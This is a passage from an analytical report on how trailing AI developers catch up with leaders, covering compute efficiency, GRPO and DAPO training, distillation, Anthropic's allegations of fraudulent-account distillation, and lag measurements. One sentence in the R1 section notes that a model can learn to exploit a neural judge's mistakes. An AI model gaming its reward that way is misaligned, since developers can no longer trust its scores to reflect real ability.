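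| Innovation | Compute multiplier | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

GPT-3, DeepSeek-V3 and their successors are all transformers, so every follower got the largest gain whatever else it changed. The smaller innovations together provided a multiplier of 2.6, which would raise a score of 50% to about 58% by the estimate from the 809 models. Most followers changed only a few of these features at a time.

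The figure of 352 is speculative. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the table. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTMs. But when they raised or lowered the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25%, the two large shifts still accounted for most of the gain.

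Training data may matter more than all the smaller architectural changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh, September 2026), Patel and Han combined open model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest dataset was 12 times as efficient as the oldest. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better data should help one recipe about as much as another.

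Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Their ten tests were also fairly easy.

Followers that build their own datasets often start from the same source, Common Crawl, so they can still end up close to the original. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most of the older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3. Better data could therefore account for a difference of several points between two similar models.

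### Controlled tests of small changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single change by training two models that are otherwise the same.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer, starting from a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the codebase used for the study. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the study's versions of them, and all six who replied said the code was correct.

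In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and kept the data, training settings and compute almost the same. The unmodified model averaged 48.3% on 12 tests, and its score varied by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation) when they retrained it with different random starting values.

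Six modifications scored better than this variation would readily explain, six scored worse, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, two improvements and five declines remained significant. The best modification, Softpick, added 0.9 points. The other improvement, HybridNorm, failed in all three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model.

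Some failures were severe. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the usual way of dividing a head's attention among tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average score by 16 points, so a follower that checked only the loss could miss a serious fault. This result is an exception to the close link between loss and test performance reported in *LLMs on the Line*.

#### Optimizers

Optimizers are easier to compare because a developer can change one without redesigning the model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The inventors of new optimizers had claimed that these trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

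Many of those claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers had used GPT-3's training settings, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. They then tuned every optimizer separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast. On ten tests, the Muon model averaged 67.0% and the AdamW model 67.2%.

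Qiu and colleagues disagree that the advantage fades. When they adjusted learning rates and weight decay correctly for model size, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared.

Neither study tested models as large as Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V4, so Muon's benefit at that scale remains uncertain. But even a factor of 1.4 would raise a score of 50% by only about three points. A badly chosen learning rate can hurt performance as much as a new optimizer improves it, so a follower may benefit more from published settings that work than from a new method.

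### The changes that nobody sees

Finished models are a selected sample, because developers usually test a change on small models first and drop it if it makes them worse. They often never mention the changes they drop. Zhipu was unusually open in reporting the attention designs it rejected for GLM-5.

The results from Zhao and colleagues show roughly how much this selection matters. The 19 modifications changed the average score by between −16.1 and +0.9 points, with a mean of −1.4. If a developer had kept only those that beat the original model, 12 would have remained, with an average gain of 0.4 points. An outsider who saw only those 12 models would conclude that small changes are harmless.

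A developer can also reject a change that would have worked elsewhere. Hyper-connections lowered the score by two points in this study and made training fail at 3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek later used a stabilized form in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of hyper-connections and did not tune the settings for each method, so their result applies only to small models trained that way.

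Selection also affects the study of 809 models, because Mertens and colleagues could include only released models. Seven of the ten developers they counted as major qualified partly because they had a model that scored above 30%, which probably exaggerates those companies' advantage. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 770 of the entries are versions of 211 base models.

Developers also choose how much compute each model gets. If they give more to their best recipes, some of the benefit of a good recipe will look like an effect of compute in the regression. The developer terms correct for a company's usual efficiency, but not for differences among its own models. Epoch AI describes a similar objection that Parker Whitfill made to an earlier estimate of software progress by its staff. That estimate assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time,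 and Whitfill argued that the true rate of progress might be as little as a ninth of the published figure.

The 41-fold spread within developers is the strongest evidence that details can matter a lot. If two models from the same developer and period were trained with the same compute, but one was at the 10th percentile of efficiency and the other at the 90th, they would score about 35% and 65%, assuming their scores were centred on 50%. The spread was even larger, at 186-fold, on a set of hard mathematics problems.

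Some of this variation comes from specialization. A model tuned for programming may do badly on general exams without being worse overall. Some comes from distillation, because the student model's compute total leaves out the compute used for the teacher. But later training can greatly change what a model does with little extra pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before they answer improved them about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though it also made them more expensive to run. Mertens and colleagues excluded such models, so their results are a weak guide to the reasoning models that developers now release.

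Small changes to the architecture or optimizer tend to have small effects on capability if the developer tests them and tunes the settings. This is not true of changes to the training data or the later stages of training, even when those changes are easy to describe.

### What "comparable" can mean

Cottier allowed a replica's score to differ from the original's by two percentage points, but gaining two points takes a larger increase in compute when scores are already high. Based on the estimate from all 809 models, moving from 50% to 52% on MMLU-Pro takes about 1.3 times as much compute, moving from 90% to 92% takes about twice as much, and moving from 95% to 97% takes nearly five times as much. Models that differ substantially therefore start to look comparable as a benchmark saturates.

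A margin expressed in compute would be more consistent. A researcher could call two models comparable if the difference in their scores corresponds to less than a doubling of compute. On MMLU-Pro, that margin is about six points near 50% but only one point near 95%. The margin would vary with the test and the sample. With the coefficient for large models, for example, it is only about four points near 50%. The researcher would also need several tests, because a model's abilities can be uneven, as sigmoid attention and specialized models show.

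Models with similar scores can take very different amounts of compute to train. Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B performed about equally well on MMLU-Pro, though Minitron's final training used a fiftieth of the compute. A developer that needs ten times the leader's compute to match its score may be unable to afford the next, larger model.

Two companies that train transformers on similar web text with similar amounts of compute will often get similar scores, even if neither has seen the other's work. Similar scores are therefore not good evidence that one developer learned from another.

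## Catching up with methods that were not published

AI21 Labs could read GPT-3's training settings in OpenAI's paper, and Zhipu could read how DeepSeek's sparse attention worked. Followers have less information when a leader shows a result but keeps the method secret. OpenAI did this with o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later.

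### What OpenAI revealed about o1

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

The announcement of o1 gave rivals some useful information. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. It also published several examples of the model's reasoning. But it left out the algorithm, the scoring rule, the training problems and the amount of compute. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the rest. Rivals therefore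 could not collect o1's reasoning in bulk and train on it.

Just knowing that something is possible can help other laboratories achieve it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success leads others to put serious effort into doing the same. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working version about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the groundwork already.

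### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek had also done some of the groundwork. Its training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which appeared seven months before o1. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Each update had four steps:

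1. **Sample several answers.** The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. **Score them by a rule.** A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code on test cases. Answers also earned credit for marking off the reasoning in the required format.
3. **Compare each answer with its group.** An answer counted as good only if it scored above the average of the 16.
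4. **Adjust the weights.** Training made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The third step gives each answer an advantage, A. If r_i is the reward for answer i, then

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 were correct, each would get only 0.58. A correct answer therefore has more influence on a hard question than on an easy one. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

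In the fourth step, DeepSeek changes the weights to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD.

Here ρ_i is the updated model's probability of answer i, divided by the answer's probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good answer's probability beyond that range in one update brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

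PPO, the usual algorithm before GRPO, needs a second model to predict rewards, often as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of sampled answers. When DeepSeek compared the two on MATH, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore saving memory, compute and tuning effort.

R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer as it began to check and revise its work. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of this behaviour. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

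R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, a figure from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. A final round of reinforcement learning added models trained to score helpfulness and safety. These stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from R1-Zero's 24.7% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose by only two points.

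| Test | o1, as announced | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little, but the models were clearly comparable.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. Most of R1's total is likewise the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pretrain its base model, V3. The tenfold difference therefore comes mainly from the base models, and is weak evidence about whose reinforcement learning was more efficient.

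R1 is hard to classify as either incremental research or multiple discovery. OpenAI had the capability first, and the results are comparable, but nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much DeepSeek's method differs from o1's. There is also little evidence that DeepSeek's method depended on o1, since DeepSeek already had GRPO. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from o1 where to put its effort and then worked out the method itself, which would put R1 between the two categories.

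### DAPO and the missing details

DeepSeek published R1's weights and its algorithm, but other teams struggled to get the same results from the recipe. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong describe their attempt in *DAPO* (2025), which came out two months after R1. They applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same base model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and they found five changes that more than made up the difference:

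| Change, added in this order | What it does | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | – | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that the length limit cut off | 36% | 6 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes long answers gradually | 41% | 3 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
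| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions with all-right or all-wrong answers | 50% | 8 |

The two length-related changes address a flaw in the scoring. A model that is cut off at the length limit normally gets the same penalty as one that answers wrongly, even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO's final version starts a small penalty at 16,384 tokens and increases it until the limit of 20,480.

Plain GRPO averages the loss within each answer before combining the answers, so a token in a long answer has less influence than one in a short answer. Token-level loss corrects for this. Dynamic sampling deals with questions whose advantages are all zero. These become more common as the model improves, so a growing share of each batch contributes nothing to training.

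Clip-higher is the most revealing change. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. This limit does not hold back tokens that are already likely, so the model soon settles into repeating the same approaches. The researchers raised the upper limit to 0.28. The revised version of DeepSeek's paper gives a value of 10 for R1, which would let the same token rise to 11%, and states that this setting "plays a crucial role in training". A contributor list credits the person who proposed it. A single number could thus be an important part of the method, and an outside team had to discover for itself that the usual value was too low.

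The individual gains are less certain than the total. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The researchers averaged 32 attempts at each, which removes much of the random variation from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The gains also depend on the order in which the techniques were added, and dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but steps are a poor measure of compute here because dynamic sampling discards some of the answers it generates.

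DAPO is nonetheless a clear case of incremental research. Its developers started from DeepSeek's algorithm, changed a few parts and slightly beat DeepSeek's score, though on only one test. They also released their code and 17,000 training problems, which others could build on. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses DAPO's version of GRPO to train models first on mathematics and then on other subjects.

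### Reported gains and retests

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) counted at least eight new algorithms, proposed by April 2025, that built on R1's recipe. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which answers the model samples. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points. Running the same model on different computers could move its average AIME score by up to 8 points.

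They then retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. Several of these models began as R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and their developers had added reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS, three versions | 28.9–31.3% | 21.3–24.7% |
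| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these gains almost vanished on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust. They may be slightly too strict about FastCuRL, whose gain of 4.7 points on the newer exam is more than twice the standard error from sampling.

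Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned from R1. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%. But Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 82.9%, so most of these projects scored lower than a model that anyone could already download. The retests did not cover DAPO, which started from a much larger base model and reported a much bigger gain.

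Even a real improvement may have little to do with the new training signal. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the correct rewards with increasingly poor ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
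| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same poor rewards usually failed on Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models. Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen's tendency, learned in pretraining, to reason by writing Python code. Qwen does better when it writes code, even though it cannot run it. GRPO's clipping tends to strengthen whatever a model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. During training, the share of Qwen's answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

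This habit can explain only about half of the gain from random rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time before training and the others 28.0%, which gives

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4%,

the starting score. If every answer had switched to code and nothing else had changed, the score would have reached 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points instead of 21.4.

A low starting score may account for some of the rest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, for comparing trained models with understated baselines. Using a different set-up, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3% on the same test, 15 points higher. From that baseline, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14, though the trained models might also score differently under that set-up.

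Researchers also disagree about whether Qwen had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how such training can activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and concluded that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Results from Shao and colleagues favour contamination as part of the explanation, because correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models.

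DAPO also used a Qwen model. All its runs started from the same model, so the base model alone can't explain the difference between 30% and 50%, but the five changes might help other model families less. More generally, a team that improves Qwen with a modified form of GRPO may owe much of its result to Alibaba's pretraining. In that case, part of the capability spread when Alibaba published the weights.

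Modified versions of GRPO continue to appear, and some developers now report the uncertainty in their results. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a gain of 6.0 points over plain GRPO, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.6. In the same tests, an earlier variant called GRPO-CARE scored half a point higher than plain GRPO with one attempt per problem and 1.1 points lower with four.

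### AlphaFold 2

Academics also came close to matching an unpublished method in biology. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. After DeepMind showed its results at CASP14, a 2020 prediction competition, outsiders knew that the program used attention to process sets of related protein sequences and that a further component turned the result directly into a structure. They did not know the detailed architecture, the training objective or the tricks that made training work.

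According to Epoch AI, a small academic team used this outline to build RoseTTAFold within about seven months. The team's paper came out on July 15, 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full description, so the team could not have copied the details. On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but that estimate depends on an assumed chip speed and could be several times too high or too low.

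RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2, while R1 matched o1 on some tests. DeepSeek had advantages that the academics behind RoseTTAFold lacked, including a strong base model of its own and an algorithm it had already tried. These two cases probably make catching up look easier than it is, because teams that fail to reproduce a secret method rarely publish the attempt.

### Distillation

A follower can also train on the leader's outputs and skip the search for a method. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples generated by its own R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate.

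| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models lost the least on MATH-500, the easiest of the three tests. GPQA requires more scientific knowledge, and even the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than nine points on it.

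Qwen2.5-32B has been trained with both reinforcement learning and distillation, so the two can be compared directly. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on AIME 2024 and DAPO's brought it to 50%, while training on R1's outputs brought it to 72.6%. Distillation required R1 to be trained first, but the distillation itself took very little compute. By the rule C = 6ND, one pass over 4 billion tokens with a model of this size takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of R1's total.

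Other teams could do the same, because R1 shows its full chain of thought. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models trained on larger models' reasoning, the gains held up much better than those from reinforcement learning. OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on R1's reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the Qwen model it started from. On the 2025 exam it scored 26.0%, compared with 7.3%. So in the year after R1, training on its outputs was a more dependable way for a small team to improve a model than modifying the training algorithm.

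### Anthropic's allegations

DeepSeek lets people train other models on R1's outputs, but Anthropic's terms of service forbid doing this with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking that rule. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

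| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning; grading answers; rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use; coding; computer use; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding by agents; tool use |

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, guessed the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, and Epoch AI used it in its own estimate for MiniMax. If the guess is roughly right, DeepSeek collected less text than it had generated with R1 for its own small models, while MiniMax collected over 30 times as much.

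Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which would partly get around a developer's decision to hide that reasoning. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic attributes the accounts to the companies using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all three companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

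Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded to Anthropic's accusation, according to iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, a reposted article that is hostile to Anthropic. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to a later American accusation that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. It rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology summarizes the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

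### Whether distillation can close a tenfold gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI asks whether companies that spend so much less can catch up through better methods, borrowed methods or distillation. It judges each approach by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

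Borrowed methods often fail this test, because leaders read followers' papers too. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it would also need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would move on in that time. Distillation favors followers more, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Epoch AI's evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat similar models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini does much worse on some tests. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold compute gap to 2.5-fold.

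Several things limit how much a follower saves through distillation. Small models can't hold all the knowledge in a large one, and distilled models may do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind. Leaders can keep their best models private. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning for its model to act well in varied settings, where the model must learn from its own mistakes.

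Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks the attention to distillation obscures another way to catch up. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. Leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new environments, and trailing companies later buy similar ones at a steep discount. A follower can therefore acquire part of a leader's training set-up without copying its outputs or working out its methods.

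### Telling the two channels apart

Incremental research passes on a method, while distillation passes on a model's outputs. The distinction can blur in practice, because a developer can use a rival's outputs within its own training method. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also use Claude to generate tasks. A company that did this would still be training its model by trial and error, but with some of the grades or tasks coming from a rival's model.

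Some copying may be accidental. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them deliberately. R1-Zero was trained from V3, so it did not start entirely free of OpenAI's influence. But its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came from rule-based rewards, and little of o1's raw reasoning was on the web to copy because OpenAI had hidden it. Other researchers can also use DAPO's open code and data to check that this kind of training works without a teacher model's answers.

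Models' outputs provide weaker evidence. Researchers have compared which words and phrases different models overuse, and some results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and notes that people have also suggested that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

A single model can also benefit from both channels. Kimi K2's design is incremental research based on DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic does not say which Kimi models, if any, Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. If K2 was one of them, its benchmark scores reflect both channels, and only Moonshot could estimate how much each contributed.

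## How quickly followers catch up

Meta took 23 months to release a replica of GPT-3. By 2026, open-weight models were matching a closed frontier model within three to ten months, according to most estimates. These figures are calendar lags, which measure the time from when the first model reaches a capability level to when a follower does.

The other way to measure speed is to track how much the cost of a given capability falls each year. The two measures can diverge. A rich company can catch up within weeks by spending heavily, even if the cost hasn't fallen. A capability can also become a hundred times cheaper while the leader stays as far ahead as before.

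### Measuring a lag

The simplest method takes a follower's score, finds the earliest frontier model that reached it, and counts the days between the two releases.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and the model scores 151.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table from May. The first model in the table to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, which scores 153.5. The best earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, scores 150.2. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days behind, or about five months.

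The score is itself an estimate, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Repeating the calculation with the two ends gives very different answers:

| Score assumed for Kimi K2.6 | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 256 days |
| 151.6 (central estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 153 days |
| 159.3 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | None; the frontier model came three days later |

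A small difference in score can also change the lag a lot. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, scores 148.1, which is 0.3 points below the low end. If it had qualified, the longest lag would have been 314 days.

The table overstates the uncertainty in one respect, because it treats the frontier models' scores as exact. The intervals for Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 all extend seven or eight points up but only three or four down, which suggests that the three share much of the error. If the index underrates every recent model by the same amount, their order stays the same.

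Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results at random many times and refits the whole index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a frontier model if it scores higher than that model in at least 5% of these versions of the index. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

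The 5% rule is lenient toward followers. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The calculation for Kimi K2.6 above is equivalent to applying this stricter rule.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in eight and a half months, or 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the stricter figure is probably a better guide to how far the central estimates trailed the frontier.

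The average lag over a period also differs from the lag on release day. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January, it was 173 days behind GPT-5. No open-weight model passed GPT-5 for the next twelve weeks, so by April 19 the lag had grown to 255 days. Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153 the next day.

The same calculation for several models that led the open-weight field at release gives these lags:

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First frontier model at that level | Lag at release |
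|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |

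These are only seven models, but the last three were all further behind than any of the first four. Epoch AI's average also rose, from three months (about 7 points) to four. The earlier figure, from October 2025, covers the period since January 2023. The later one covers only five months of 2026, so the increase could reflect a few slow months as easily as a lasting change.

Lags for open-weight models are the best studied, but they can overstate how long a wealthy company needs to catch up. Meta's Muse Spark, which Meta offers only as a service, scored 155.1 in April 2026, 62 days after Anthropic and OpenAI both passed that level on February 5.

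### How the lag depends on the test

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made another comparison. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July, covers only hacking skills.

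| Comparison | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, complete simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

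The same model was therefore between three and seven months behind, depending on what the testers measured.

The measured lag can differ even more between two general indices. DeepSeek-V3 was 105 days behind on the ECI, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with Claude 3 Opus and puts the lag at 9.8 months. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores six points higher than Claude 3 Opus.

Estimates of the lag can change even within a single index. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Kimi K2 scores 134.8, a level the frontier had reached ten months before K2's release. In the May 2026 table, the same model scores 140.6, and the lag falls to under seven months. Epoch AI had more benchmark results by then, and refitting the index moved older models up or down.

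#### Public and private benchmarks

Public benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

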